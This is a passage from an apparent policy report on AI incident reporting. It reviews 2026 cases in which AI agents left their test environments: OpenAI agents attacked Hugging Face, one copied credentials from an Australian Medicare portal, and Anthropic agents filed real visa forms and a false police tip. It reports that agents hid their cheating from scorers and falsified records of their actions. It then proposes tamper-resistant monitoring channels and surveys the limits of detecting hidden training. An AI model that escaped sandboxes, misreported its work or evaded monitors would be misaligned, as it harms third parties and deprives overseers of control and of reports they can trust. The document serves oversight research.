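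Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, examine each of these conditions. They think the agents arguably deceived OpenAI by trying to pass its test with stolen information, though the agents may simply have used every available means. The deception must also occur outside an evaluation designed to elicit it. Arnold and Llerena think the attack arguably meets this condition, since the evaluation was meant to measure hacking skill in a controlled environment. The event must also demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk. This condition is the hardest to satisfy because the attack did limited damage and fell far short of mass injury or destruction.

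KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports instead that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena's reading fits the statute better, because the exclusion covers only evaluations designed to elicit deception.

METR's report, which came out after the article and the hearing, strengthens the case that the agents were deceptive. Agents had tried to conceal their cheating, and more than 7% of the transcripts contained false records of what an agent had done. However, the false records the investigators saw were obvious trial runs. The agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive people, and most of the concealment was aimed at the automatic scorer.

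This evidence became public 38 days after OpenAI detected the activity, whereas SB 53 allows 15 days for a report. Arnold and Llerena object that, under the law, a company may need to investigate fully before it knows whether an event is reportable, although reports are meant to give officials the facts they need to investigate. The Office of Emergency Services answered criticism by saying SB 53 was never meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. That defence is weak here because hundreds of a developer's own agents had escaped its control and attacked another company, though it would be reasonable for an ordinary theft of customer data.

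#### Why the EU was told

OpenAI notified the EU authorities, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and a serious cybersecurity breach can qualify even if nobody is hurt. Companies' lawyers have one less reason to hesitate over reporting because the Commission's published reporting template makes clear that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, as act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes.

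*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (Herbosch and Bastians, 2026), an article on the legal site Lawfare, argues that the Hugging Face attack was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be. One possible gap is unreleased models. The EU's safety requirements apply to models deployed in the EU, and this attack involved a commercial model as well as a research model. If only the research model had been involved, OpenAI might have argued that it had no duty to report. The Commission could remove the doubt by stating that the duty covers any model above the compute threshold that a company runs, including one it never sells.

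### The Australian Medicare portal, June

The breach in Australia involved this kind of model. On 18 June, an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicines gained access to non-public files on a government portal that publishes statistics about Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. According to the company's account, reproduced in IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), the model was an internal experiment without the full safeguards of OpenAI's public products. It copied internal files and credentials and wrote files to the server, but OpenAI found no evidence that it had seen anyone's medical records.

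The Hugging Face attack prompted OpenAI to search its models' earlier activity, and that search uncovered the Medicare breach. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses nearly 100 pages of messages, which the government released in November, to reconstruct what happened next. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after a review of "billions" of training and evaluation runs. On 10 September, OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that operates the portal.

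Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* gives the most widely quoted figure for the delay. The 84 days run from the American date of the breach to the Australian date of the email. In Australian time, the breach happened early on 19 June, so the gap was 83 days. OpenAI recorded the incident within 54 days and took at least 29 more to send the email. The evidence had been in its records since June, and staff found it about three weeks after the Hugging Face attack gave them a reason to look.

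The email was delayed further because it went to an inbox for security tips from the public, which staff checked once a day. They saw it about 36 hours later. They confirmed the flaw on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening, more than five days after the email arrived. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard about the flaw on 19 September.

OpenAI also made an important error in the email, writing that it had found no evidence of access to credentials. A briefing for the responsible minister repeated this on 18 September, but by the end of the month OpenAI was saying that the model had retrieved credentials. Although first notices can contain mistakes, OpenAI could reasonably have been expected to get this point right after four weeks of preparation, because stolen credentials can let an intruder return.

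OpenAI's reporting framework, published on 16 September, might not have helped. It aims to publish incidents within six business days if they are ready to disclose, and within 12 if they need a minor investigation. Incidents that affect a third party go on a "Slow Track", under which the company aims to publish a first notice as soon as possible. The victim needs to hear before anyone else, even though caution about publishing makes sense while its system is still vulnerable.

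The rapid review behind Australia's planned reporting duty considered whether existing processes could handle AI-related cyber incidents. Prime Minister Albanese said OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had acknowledged that the company's protocols "were not up to scratch". Katy Gallagher, the minister responsible for Services Australia, admitted the agency could have managed its inbox better.

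### Anthropic's visa forms and false police tip

On 9 October, Anthropic disclosed a set of less damaging incidents. In one, the company asked a model to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. Hoefer writes that when the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it there. Anthropic's agents filed 20 visa applications this way in May and August. All were incomplete, so the department did not process them.

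The White House said that Anthropic discovered the incidents in late September and disclosed them to its task force on 9 October, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Reveals Claude AI Model Went Rogue, Submitted Fake Tip To Police*. The model filed the first applications in May, so they went unreported to the task force for 131 to 161 days, depending on the exact filing date. Anthropic also notified each agency involved.

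The second incident was a false tip about an unsolved murder. On 18 July, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page belonged to the Philadelphia police, and the model used the form on it to claim that it might have information about the case. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* reports that Anthropic found the tip on 28 September, 72 days later, and told the police on 7 October. The police called the delay "unacceptable". Anthropic stopped the testing process that had produced the tip.

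The tip did no known harm because the website had marked it as spam and never forwarded it to investigators. The police did not know about it until Anthropic told them, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic’s Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026). Under the test suggested earlier, whether luck or the last remaining safeguard prevented a reportable incident, the tip could deserve an individual near-miss report, but it would be hard to justify waking an official for it.

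### Which definitions and deadlines applied

The table applies the rules to each incident. The entries are judgements based on the public facts, except for the California officials' decision on Hugging Face and OpenAI's notice to the EU.

| Incident | California SB 53 | EU AI Act and Code | Federal guidance, had it existed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Not reportable, according to state officials | Reported by OpenAI as an incident | Control incident |
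| Medicare portal | Probably not reportable: no injury, and no clear sign that the model deceived OpenAI | Uncertain: possibly a serious breach, but by an internal model | Probably a control incident |
| Visa forms | Not reportable: no injury or known deception of Anthropic | Probably not reportable: very little harm | Probably a control incident |
| Police tip | Not reportable: the false statement was to the police, not Anthropic | Probably not reportable: no serious harm | Uncertain |

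The police tip is hard to classify under the federal guidance because Anthropic had asked the model to do tasks on random websites. Submitting a form was arguably part of the assignment, even though Anthropic did not want the model to lie to the police. The visa case is clearer because Anthropic intended the model to use a practice form, but the model went to the real one.

If all the rules had applied, their deadlines would have fallen on the following dates. The 24-hour notice is the one proposed in the previous section for agents that may have reached an outside system. The dates in the EU column are based on the assumption that the first two incidents would count as serious cybersecurity breaches and the rest as "other serious harm".

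| Incident | First to notice | Start of deadline | 24-hour notice due | EU report due | SB 53 report due | Actual notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Hugging Face, by 16 July | 19 July; 20 July for the EU | 20 July | 25 July | 3 August | Hugging Face, 20 July |
| Medicare portal | OpenAI, by 12 August | 12 August | 13 August | 17 August | 27 August | Services Australia, 10 September |
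| Visa forms | Anthropic, late September | Late September | One day later | 15 days later | 15 days later | White House, 9 October |
| Police tip | Anthropic, 28 September | 28 September | 29 September | 13 October | 13 October | Police, 7 October |

If each incident had qualified and the 72 hours had started on detection, New York's limit would have expired on 22 July for Hugging Face, 15 August for the Medicare portal and 1 October for the police tip.

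A binding deadline would have made the greatest difference in the Medicare case. Even California's 15-day limit would have produced a report two weeks before OpenAI's email, though to California rather than Services Australia. A 15-day limit would have made no difference to the police tip, because Anthropic contacted the police after nine days.

Arnold and Llerena suggest that deadlines could be relaxed for many events, including some like the Hugging Face breach, so that companies can concentrate on repairs. Relaxed deadlines are sensible for the full report to a regulator but a poor rule for telling victims. The Medicare portal stayed online for at least 34 days after OpenAI recorded the flaw, and the portal's owner had no warning from OpenAI for at least the first 29 days.

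### Where the time went

The next table splits each delay into the time before and after detection. The time after detection covers both deciding whether to report and sending the notice, because the published dates do not separate the two.

| Incident | From event to detection by the developer | From detection to notice | Signal that could have shortened the delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 8 days | 1 day | Contact with an outside system from a test environment that should be offline |
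| Medicare portal | Up to 54 days | At least 29 days | Repeated attempts by an agent to enter an outside system after it refuses access |
| Visa forms | About four to five months for the first ones | About one to three weeks, to the White House | Any form that an agent in training or testing submits to a government website |
| Police tip | 72 days | 9 days | Same as for the visa forms |

Detection was the longest stage in every case, accounting for about 89% of the delay at Hugging Face and in Philadelphia, and up to 65% in Australia. Only the Medicare case also had a long delay after detection. Those 29 days could reflect slow investigation, legal caution or neglect, and the four dates recommended for each incident report would help to distinguish between these.

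Google was also slow, taking roughly four months to confirm that its Gemini model had breached three companies in May, according to TechRadar. These figures probably understate the problem because they cover only incidents that companies eventually found and disclosed. The TechRadar writer, who works for a security company, estimates that more than 80 incidents occurred between July and October, of which developers had disclosed roughly 30.

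Even if the developers had notified those affected one day after detecting each incident, the Philadelphia police would have waited 73 days to be told and Services Australia up to 55. A regulator therefore also needs a duty to look for incidents. A weekly search for agents that had submitted forms or ignored refusals on outside systems, followed by notice within a day, could have cut both delays to about eight days. This assumes the search would have identified the events, which nobody has tested.

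A weekly search would have been too slow for the Hugging Face attack, which lasted three days. The developer needed an immediate alert, and a simple rule could have raised one on any outside contact, because the test environment should have had none. The same rule would be useless for agents doing research on the web, since it would raise an alert every time one opened a page.

The victim could have provided another signal. On 16 July, Hugging Face knew that AI agents had attacked it but not which developer was running them. If a regulator had been able to send details of the attack to every frontier developer and require them to search their records within 24 hours, OpenAI might have recognised its agents by 17 July, three days earlier than it did. This would work only if developers kept searchable records of their agents' outside connections.

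Evidence can also be lost when detection is slow. TechRadar notes that organisations typically keep the relevant logs for 90 days. OpenAI's email reached Services Australia on day 83, so an agency with that policy would have had a week left to save them. Under the same policy, logs of the visa applications filed in May would have been gone by the end of August, about a month before Anthropic found the problem. The State Department would then have had to rely on Anthropic's records to learn what its agents had done.

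## Building an automatic reporting channel

Evidence of the Medicare breach was in OpenAI's records for weeks before anyone looked for it. An automatic reporting channel could shorten such delays by checking each record against agreed rules as soon as it arrives, although it can only report events that those rules describe. According to MeriTalk, participants in NIST's May workshop warned that agent failures may unfold faster than people can react, which is another reason to automate.

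### From a log entry to a telephone call

Suppose a regulator wants to know whenever an agent tries to reach an outside system from a test environment that should be offline. A report of each attempt would pass through seven parts of the channel.

| Part | What it does | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Source system | The environment's network gateway records an attempted connection at 02:10 | The agent finds a route that bypasses the gateway |
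| Collector | A separate program copies the entry within seconds | An update changes the log's format, and the program skips entries |
| Aggregation and redaction | Software counts attempts per minute and removes prompts, passwords and customers' names | The summary leaves out details that investigators need |
| Signing and time-stamping | Software adds the time, a serial number and a digital signature | The clock is wrong, or an intruder steals the signing key |
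| Transmission | An encrypted link carries the message to the regulator | The link fails |
| Receipt | The regulator's server checks the signature and serial number, then sends an acknowledgement | The server stores the message, but no screen displays it |
| Rule that calls a person | Any count above zero makes the software telephone the developer's engineer and the regulator's officer on duty | Nobody answers |

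Redaction protects privacy but can make a record useless. In August 2026, the US cybersecurity agency CISA published a logging guide for federal agencies. According to Help Net Security's *CISA’s logging guidance works beyond government* (2026), CISA warned that logs can fail investigators if they arrive late, carry unreliable times or contain only summaries. The developer should therefore keep the original entry and include its hash, a short code that software calculates from the entry's contents, in the message. If someone later altered the entry, its hash would no longer match the regulator's copy.

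A digital signature shows that a message came from the holder of a secret key and that nobody has changed it since, but it cannot show that the gateway saw every connection. If messages have serial numbers, a regulator that receives number 4,812 and then 4,814 knows that one is missing.

Some source systems will be AI monitors. CISA's guide treats AI outputs as derived data rather than authoritative records of events. Events ("the agent tried to connect to this address") and monitors' judgments ("the monitor judged the agent deceptive") should therefore be in separate fields, and the judgment's field should also include the monitor's version.

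If neither person acknowledges the call within 15 minutes, the software could phone the next people on a list and pause the affected run, as OpenAI has proposed for priority alerts during training.

### Three types of channel

| Type | What the regulator receives | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant feed | Agreed figures at fixed intervals | It shows changes before an alert and exposes a broken link quickly | It reveals the developer's normal business as well as its emergencies |
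| Feed switched on by an alert | Detailed data during an emergency | It discloses little in normal times | It starts only when someone or something recognises the emergency |
| Data held by the developer, which the regulator may query | Answers to particular questions | Raw data stay with the developer | The regulator must know what to ask, and the records must still exist |

A constant feed is practical only if it is small. Suppose 15 developers each run a million agents a day, and each agent produces a one-megabyte transcript. Sending every transcript would mean transferring 15 terabytes a day, or about 5.5 petabytes a year. If each developer instead sent a 100-byte message every minute, the total would be about two megabytes a day.

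The US government has already had trouble with indiscriminate collection. After several federal agencies lacked the records to investigate major breaches, a 2021 memo required agencies to keep far more security logs. The Office of Management and Budget replaced that memo in May 2026, having concluded that keeping vast quantities of logs without a clear use was neither feasible nor cost-effective for most agencies, according to Federal News Network's *CISA wants agencies to maximize ‘insight’ from cyber data logging* (2026).

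A feed that starts only after an alert discloses less than a continuous one, but it can start too late. OpenAI detected suspicious activity six days after the Hugging Face attack had ended, so a feed sending only new data from then on would have included nothing from the attack itself. An alert-triggered feed should therefore begin with stored data from, say, the previous 30 days.

Queries suit questions nobody anticipated, such as whether a developer's agents had contacted Hugging Face during the July attack. The developer's software would run the search and return a count, so the regulator would not need to hold millions of private transcripts. CISA's guide offers some support for this arrangement, warning that a central store is worse than well-governed separate ones if centralising the data removes context or causes long delays.

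A series of harmless-looking queries can still expose a customer. If one query returns 500 requests about a certain toxin for all customers, and another returns 488 for all customers except one hospital, the hospital made 12. A list of approved queries and a minimum group size would make this harder. The developer must also keep its records long enough. Federal agencies must keep logs searchable for six months and retrievable for a year. Under that rule, the logs of Anthropic's visa applications from May would still have been searchable when the company found the problem in late September.

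A regulator would probably need all three types: a constant feed for a handful of counts, a detailed feed after an alert, and queries for everything else.

### The nuclear emergency link

Since the early 1990s, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has used a data feed that is switched on by an alert. During the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, staff passed on reactor data by voice. The NRC's guidance for plant operators, *Emergency Response Data System*, says that routine figures took too long to send, there were too many errors, and experts spent their time checking doubtful numbers. At worst, a wrong number could have led the NRC to give local officials bad advice.

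The replacement, the Emergency Response Data System (ERDS), links a plant's computers directly to the NRC. *Immediate notification requirements for operating nuclear power reactors*, in the online edition of US federal regulations (eCFR), requires the operator to activate ERDS as soon as possible, and no later than one hour after declaring an alert or a more serious emergency. A copy of the ERDS rule on CustomsMobile lists what each reactor must send. A pressurised water reactor must send about 30 kinds of measurement, covering the reactor core and its cooling systems, the containment building, radioactivity, and the weather.

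The connection follows a fixed sequence:

1. The plant's computer sends a link request with its name and local time.
2. The NRC's computer accepts the request and tells the plant to begin.
3. The plant sends a packet every 15 seconds, in which each value has an identifier and a tag showing whether the reading is good, suspect or missing.
4. If the NRC's computer does not respond, the plant tries again every minute. After five minutes without a response, its staff contact the NRC before disconnecting.

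Each packet ends with a checksum, which the plant calculates by adding up the numerical codes of the characters. This catches many transmission errors but would not stop a forger, who could recalculate it. It also misses some accidental errors, such as "19" becoming "91", because the order of the characters does not affect the total. An AI channel should use a digital signature instead.

AI regulators could usefully copy the way the NRC chose its data. The NRC first decided that its main job in an accident would be to monitor the operator and make sure the operator recommended the right protection for people nearby. It then chose the four groups of measurements to suit that job. They include wind direction because it affects where radioactive material will go. If an AI regulator's main emergency job is to warn victims, it needs the addresses that an agent has contacted much more than it needs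 the model's benchmark scores.

The comparison with reactors fails when the regulator has to interpret the numbers. Engineers know what pressures and temperatures a reactor can withstand, and those limits don't change from month to month. Most AI indicators, such as the share of research led by AI, have no known safe range. Automatic alerts therefore suit AI signals whose normal value is known in advance, such as the number of contacts with outside systems from an offline environment (normally zero), the number of unapproved copies of model weights (also zero) and whether the monitor is running (normally yes). The channel can deliver the other figures quickly, but a person still has to interpret them.

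Two features of ERDS would be weaknesses in a reporting channel for AI. Operators have an hour to start the feed after they declare an emergency, so a slow decision delays the data, as with the reporting deadlines discussed earlier. For AI, a signal such as an outside contact should switch on the feed automatically. The nuclear rule also doesn't require plants to add measurements that their computers don't already hold. In AI, that exemption would favour developers with poor monitoring, because they would have less to send.

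The nuclear rules are also changing. Under newer regulations for some reactors, operators activate their data links as their own emergency plans specify, according to the eCFR. In July, NRC (2026) proposed making flexible, performance-based emergency planning available to all reactor types. The announcement does not mention ERDS.

### What to do when readings are missing

US rules on continuous emissions monitoring address a different problem, which is that a polluter could benefit from a broken instrument. Plants that burn fuel must measure pollutants such as sulphur dioxide every hour. When a reading is missing, the plant's software fills in a substitute value, which gets higher as the monitor becomes less reliable. The table gives the standard procedure for sulphur dioxide from eCFR's *Missing Data Substitution Procedures*. "Recent" means the last 720 hours of valid readings.

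| Share of operating hours with valid data | Short gap | Longer gap |
|---|---|---|
| 95% or more | Up to 24 hours: average of the readings just before and after | That average or the 90th percentile of recent readings, whichever is higher |
| 90% to 95% | Up to 8 hours: the same average | That average or the 95th percentile, whichever is higher |
| 80% to 90% | Highest recent reading | Highest recent reading |
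| Below 80% | Maximum potential concentration | Maximum potential concentration |

Suppose a plant with a reliable monitor loses 30 hours of data. The readings just before and after the gap are 200 parts per million. The 90th percentile of recent readings is 350, meaning only a tenth were higher. The plant must report 350 for every missing hour, even if the true level never rose above 200. The operator can avoid this by using a certified backup monitor, so the rule also gives plants a reason to invest in reliable equipment.

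A plant could still underreport a spike in emissions under this rule. If sulphur dioxide rose to 900 for ten hours and the monitor was off for those hours, the plant would report 200. Since the share covers the last 8,760 operating hours, a plant could lose 438 hours of data before the limit for short gaps fell from 24 hours to eight. Regulators may be able to accept this risk for a pollutant whose effects depend largely on the total released. But AI agents can break into another company's systems in a few hours, so replacing missing data about them with an average would be dangerous and should never be allowed.

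Harsh substitute values are also hard to define for AI. A power plant has a maximum potential concentration, and a hacking test has a maximum score of 100%. But the number of times agents try to escape has no natural maximum. A very high number made up by a regulator would distort the data without making anyone safer.

A better equivalent is to stop activity that nobody can monitor. According to The Vanguard USA, the federal guidance of October 2026 recommends that developers have shutdown policies for monitor outages and tampering, and that they check that monitors, logs and shutdown mechanisms work before restarting agents. Like a harsh substitute value, a shutdown makes an outage costly for the developer, and it also prevents harm while monitoring is down.

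The channel must distinguish a broken monitor from a broken link to the regulator. If only the link fails, agents can keep working while staff report by telephone, and the developer's software can store the messages and send them later with their original times. If the monitor fails, a backup should take over. Without a backup, agents with access to code or networks might have to stop after ten minutes. The developer should investigate any gap in the data that began while agents were running, because one of them may have caused it.

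### Keeping the channel working

Developers and regulators need a shared dictionary that defines each field. The NRC keeps a library with the description and units of every data point, partly because instruments differ between plants. An AI entry would need more detail. For example, the entry for "outside contacts" would have to specify whether ten attempts to reach the same address count as one contact or ten, and whether a shared store of software packages inside the company counts as outside.

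A regular signal, usually called a heartbeat, shows that the link is working. Without one, an empty screen could mean that nothing has happened or that a cable is unplugged. ERDS normally carries data only in emergencies, and the NRC tests each plant's link every quarter, so some faults could go unnoticed for up to three months. An AI developer's software could instead send a short message every minute, even when every count is zero. The regulator could telephone after five minutes of silence, following the NRC's timetable. A prolonged loss should itself be reportable, as it is for nuclear operators, who must notify the NRC within eight hours of a major loss of offsite communications.

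A heartbeat tests only the link, so the parties also need drills that start at the source of the data. An inspector could make a harmless connection attempt from an offline environment at 03:00 on an unannounced date, and time how long a person at each end takes to answer.

Software changes can make a channel's data unreadable or misleading even while messages keep arriving. Nuclear operators must give at least 30 days' notice of changes that could affect the format or communication protocol, but they may report changes to data points up to 30 days afterwards. Reporting data point changes that late would be too slow for AI, where a new model or monitor could change what a figure means several times a year. Each message should list the dictionary, model and monitor versions, and the developer should announce any change of definition before it takes effect.

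The most important difference from a power plant is that AI agents may interfere with the systems that monitor them. Agents at AI companies write code, and some have tried to conceal misbehaviour. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the federal guidance tells developers to assume, when designing controls, that agents will often find and exploit weaknesses. The collector and the signing key should therefore be on machines that the monitored agents cannot reach, with separate passwords. People should review every change to the collector's code, even if an AI system wrote it. CISA's guide similarly describes logging infrastructure as a "security-critical capability", because an attacker who controls it can hide other attacks.

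The channel must not become a way into the developer's systems. The NRC can receive data from a nuclear plant but cannot open a connection to it, and operators must isolate the link from any safety system it touches. Equipment that only lets data flow outwards would give an AI developer similar protection, which should partly answer the objection that a government link could help thieves steal model weights. Queries are harder to secure because they have to travel inwards. The developer could copy its logs to a separate store with no route back to the training cluster, and let the regulator query only that copy.

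### What exists for AI in December 2026

Developers can already build some of these parts from existing tools. OpenTelemetry is a widely used open standard for recording what software does. Its traces link the steps of one task, such as an agent's request to a model, a database search and a tool call. Its conventions for AI include standard names for items such as prompts and token counts. These conventions could supply part of a reporting dictionary, but regulators and developers would still have to define what counts as an escape or a safeguard failure.

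*Traccia* (Naik, Saroj et al., 2026) describes a platform that adds governance functions to OpenTelemetry. The platform stores traces in a ledger with hashes, so that later changes are detectable, and automatically assembles evidence for particular articles of the EU AI Act. The work comes largely from Algen.AI, the company behind the product, so its claims need independent testing. The articles covered concern matters such as record-keeping, human oversight and transparency, but do not include Article 55, which sets out the duty to report serious incidents. Traccia could therefore be a model for the collecting and signing stages, but a regulator would have to specify different content.

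*Who judges the judges* (Dussert, 2026) presents GovLLM, an open-source prototype that continuously scores a system's compliance as people use it. Small AI models each judge the system on criteria such as data protection or transparency, and disagreement between them signals that a person should be called in. All the data stay on the operator's machines, which would suit a reporting channel based on queries.

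Dussert's test results suggest that an AI judge's scores should not trigger reports by themselves. Dussert compared four judges with reference answers for 49 cases and found agreement of between 51.5% and 69.1%. The judges answered yes-or-no checklists, on which random guessing would agree about half the time. Changing the order of the questions lowered agreement by up to 25 percentage points. These were small models running on a laptop, and larger ones might do better. Even so, a count of connections at a gateway is much easier to verify than an AI judge's compliance score.

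NIST has begun to consider what AI monitoring should record. According to its report on the May workshop, which drew more than 400 participants, ordinary security tools monitor networks, devices and user accounts, and may miss malicious instructions in a prompt or a change in a model's behaviour. ExecutiveGov reports that participants recommended "reasoning-layer telemetry", meaning records of what happens as an AI system reasons and acts. Participants also noted that AI systems can respond differently to the same conditions, so investigators may be unable to reproduce an incident later, which makes records from the time of the event especially valuable. They wanted contracts to guarantee access to any of these records held by cloud providers and other suppliers.

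NIST plans to examine how its log management guidance should cover telemetry, model lifecycle events and evidence for investigations. It also plans work on information sharing and on tracing what AI systems do. Participants at its workshop saw a conflict between keeping prompts and outputs for investigators and protecting the private information in them, which is a good reason to leave raw records with the developer. The plans have no deadlines and concern incident response in general. No session on the workshop agenda was specifically about data feeds from developers to regulators.

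The known reporting arrangements rely on people to write and send the reports. There is no example of a developer automatically sending machine-generated monitoring data to a government in the American, European and Australian reporting schemes described above, in OpenAI's and Anthropic's incident disclosures, or in the accounts of NIST's work. A confidential arrangement could exist.

A regulator could first pilot three fields: a heartbeat, the monitor's status, and the number of outside contacts from offline environments. None of these would reveal a company's research strategy, and each has a known normal value. After several months of unannounced drills, the regulator would know how often the link failed and how quickly people responded. It could then decide whether to add figures that are harder to interpret.

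## What automatic data can and cannot reveal about training and deployment

Unlike the three fields in that pilot, most automatic data fit several explanations, even when every reading is accurate. A cluster at full power may be training a new model or running an old one for customers.

### Chip-hours and the compute bound

A chip-hour is one chip running for one hour. Developers' systems count chip-hours automatically, and a regulator can use the count to limit how much computation took place:

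total operations = chips × peak operations per second × utilisation × seconds

Suppose 100,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations per second, run for 30 days at 40% of that speed. Thirty days is 2.592 million seconds, so the total is 10⁵ × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 2.592 × 10⁶, or about 1.04 × 10²⁶ operations, just above California's threshold of 10²⁶. No training run could have used more than that total on those chips in that month.

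The developer supplies the utilisation figure, and the bound is only as reliable as that figure. At 100% utilisation, the same chips would perform 2.6 × 10²⁶ operations. A cautious regulator would treat this as the ceiling and 1.04 × 10²⁶ as an estimate. The developer must also state the number format, because chips work faster with less precise numbers. Nvidia's A100, for instance, peaks at 312 trillion operations per second in a 16-bit format and 624 trillion in an 8-bit one.

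The total does not show what the operations were for. They could all have gone into one pre-training run that crossed California's threshold, or into two runs that each stayed well below it. They could also have gone into reinforcement learning or thousands of small experiments. The hypothetical model with 200 billion parameters uses 4 × 10¹¹ operations per token, so the same total could have produced about 260 trillion tokens for customers.

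The bound is most useful when it is low. A company with 5,000 such chips would perform about 1.6 × 10²⁵ operations in 90 days at 40% utilisation, and 3.9 × 10²⁵ at full speed. The regulator could be sure that no run on those chips had reached 10²⁶ operations that quarter, without relying on the company's account of its work.

### What a power meter adds

Regulators could check the chip-hours with a meter on the electricity supply, without relying on the developer's software. Every operation uses energy, so total energy limits total computation. But the energy per operation varies, partly with the numbers the chip is multiplying.

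*Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) calculates how much hidden work could go undetected even with a perfect power meter. On A100 chips, declared 16-bit work used between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per operation, and the least energy-intensive hidden work used 0.51. A developer whose declared work was near the low end of that range could therefore use the energy it saved for hidden work, and the total would still be plausible for the declared work alone.

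They express hidden work as a share of everything the chip could have done in the declared format. If declared work takes up a share h of that capacity, hidden work cannot exceed the smaller of two limits:

energy limit = h × (2.19 − 1.10) ÷ 0.51 + 0.26

time limit = (1 − h) × 2

The 0.26 allows for uncertainty about the power a chip draws when it is not computing. The time limit includes a factor of two because hidden work could use the faster 8-bit format. At h = 0.42, both limits equal 1.16, so the meter could not rule out hidden work larger than the chip's declared capacity. This is a theoretical worst case, and in experiments the researchers managed to hide 0.41.

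The bound falls to 0.071 if the verifier can also rerun the declared work, observe the chip's clock speed and assume hidden work resembles two model configurations the researchers measured. It falls to 0.059 if the verifier can also assume the chip was in use throughout, which rules out the very low power draw of a chip that has not started work. Nobody yet has a deployable way to observe the clock speed independently, and rerunning the work helps very little without one. Even 5.9% of the peak capacity of the 100,000-chip cluster would be 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations a month, which is above the EU's threshold. That figure depends on a result for single chips of one type holding for a whole cluster, which the paper does not establish.

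Power readings are better at exposing large discrepancies. If a developer declares 50,000 chips at a site that draws enough electricity for 100,000, the regulator has a good reason to visit.

### Telling training from serving users

Researchers have also tried to identify the type of work from physical measurements. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) cites earlier studies whose classifiers were about 95% accurate, but those studies did not include operators trying to hide anything. Research from 2026 does include such operators.

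Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, took nine readings a second from chips' built-in sensors, including power, temperature and memory use. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around one chip's power cables. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, used a similar probe but trained his detector only on permitted work, so it would flag anything unfamiliar. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated a single meter for a whole data centre.

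| Study | Test conditions | Main result | Disguised training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | 1,404 runs on nine types of Nvidia chip | 98.2% accuracy | 43–87% detected for the hardest disguises, when new to the classifier |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | 930 five-second recordings on one H200 chip, with 17 AI models | 97% accuracy | 48–88% detected for the hardest disguise, or at least 98% with an extra rule |
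| Kimpson | 23.4 hours of recordings on one H200 chip, with one small model | One false alarm in 8.8 hours | All 188 hidden episodes detected, after a median of 3 seconds |
| Kimpson and colleagues | Simulated data only, in five-minute windows | At least 96% detected, with 1% false alarms | At least 87% detected within a day for the strongest disguise |

Disguising training makes it less efficient. The methods that Gargiulo and Kulp tested slowed training by 28–69%. In small-scale trials for the data-centre study, the most effective disguises required 93–267% more computation to train an equally good model.

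Even a small error rate produces many false alarms on a large cluster. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier wrongly detected training in about 3% of the 30-second windows that contained none. At that rate, if 100,000 chips were all serving users, about 3,000 would appear to be training at any moment. Kimpson's detector raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours, which would become more than 11,000 an hour if each of the 100,000 chips had its own detector. A regulator would have to look for alarms that persist on many connected chips at once, as they should in a large training run.

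The source of the readings matters as much as their accuracy. Built-in sensors report through software that the developer controls, so Rahman and Tajdari's result depends on tamper-resistant hardware. An outside probe avoids this problem but needs physical access to the chip. Kimpson's method requires someone to first record what permitted work looks like. If the developer secretly trained a model during those recordings, the detector could later miss training.

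A detection also provides limited information. The data-centre method detects a rhythm that repeats roughly once a second as chips alternate between computing and exchanging results. Large batches of ordinary requests can produce a similar rhythm. The method also cannot measure the size of a run, so a facility with permission for small training jobs would trigger it too.

Reinforcement learning can be hard to distinguish from deployment because the model spends part of the run generating attempts at tasks, which is the same kind of computation as serving users. None of the three studies that used real chips lists it among its ordinary training workloads. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that training and inference may become harder to separate as the two converge. A classifier that works well on today's fine-tuning could therefore do worse on reinforcement learning,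 which developers now rely on more.

### Network traffic

Network equipment can record how much data passes between two machines, and when. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes how these records might help identify training. Large-scale training connects thousands of chips that constantly exchange intermediate results. Efficient inference needs only dozens to low hundreds of closely connected chips, and little data needs to pass between groups. Sustained heavy traffic across 10,000 chips would therefore suggest training, although the paper labels such differences speculative.

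What a regulator can learn depends on where the monitoring equipment is installed. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes tapping the connections of individual chips as very difficult. Taps between servers or racks are an alternative, but they reveal less the further they are from the chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a tap on a data centre's outer links, which carry traffic to and from customers. A training run that stayed inside the building might leave almost no trace on those links.

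The volume of a data transfer alone is also ambiguous. At two bytes per parameter, the weights of the hypothetical 200-billion-parameter model take up 400 gigabytes, the same as about 100 billion tokens of plain text at four bytes each. If 400 gigabytes went to an unfamiliar address overnight, the regulator should ask whether someone had stolen the model, but an encrypted backup of a dataset would look the same.

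### Job records and token counts

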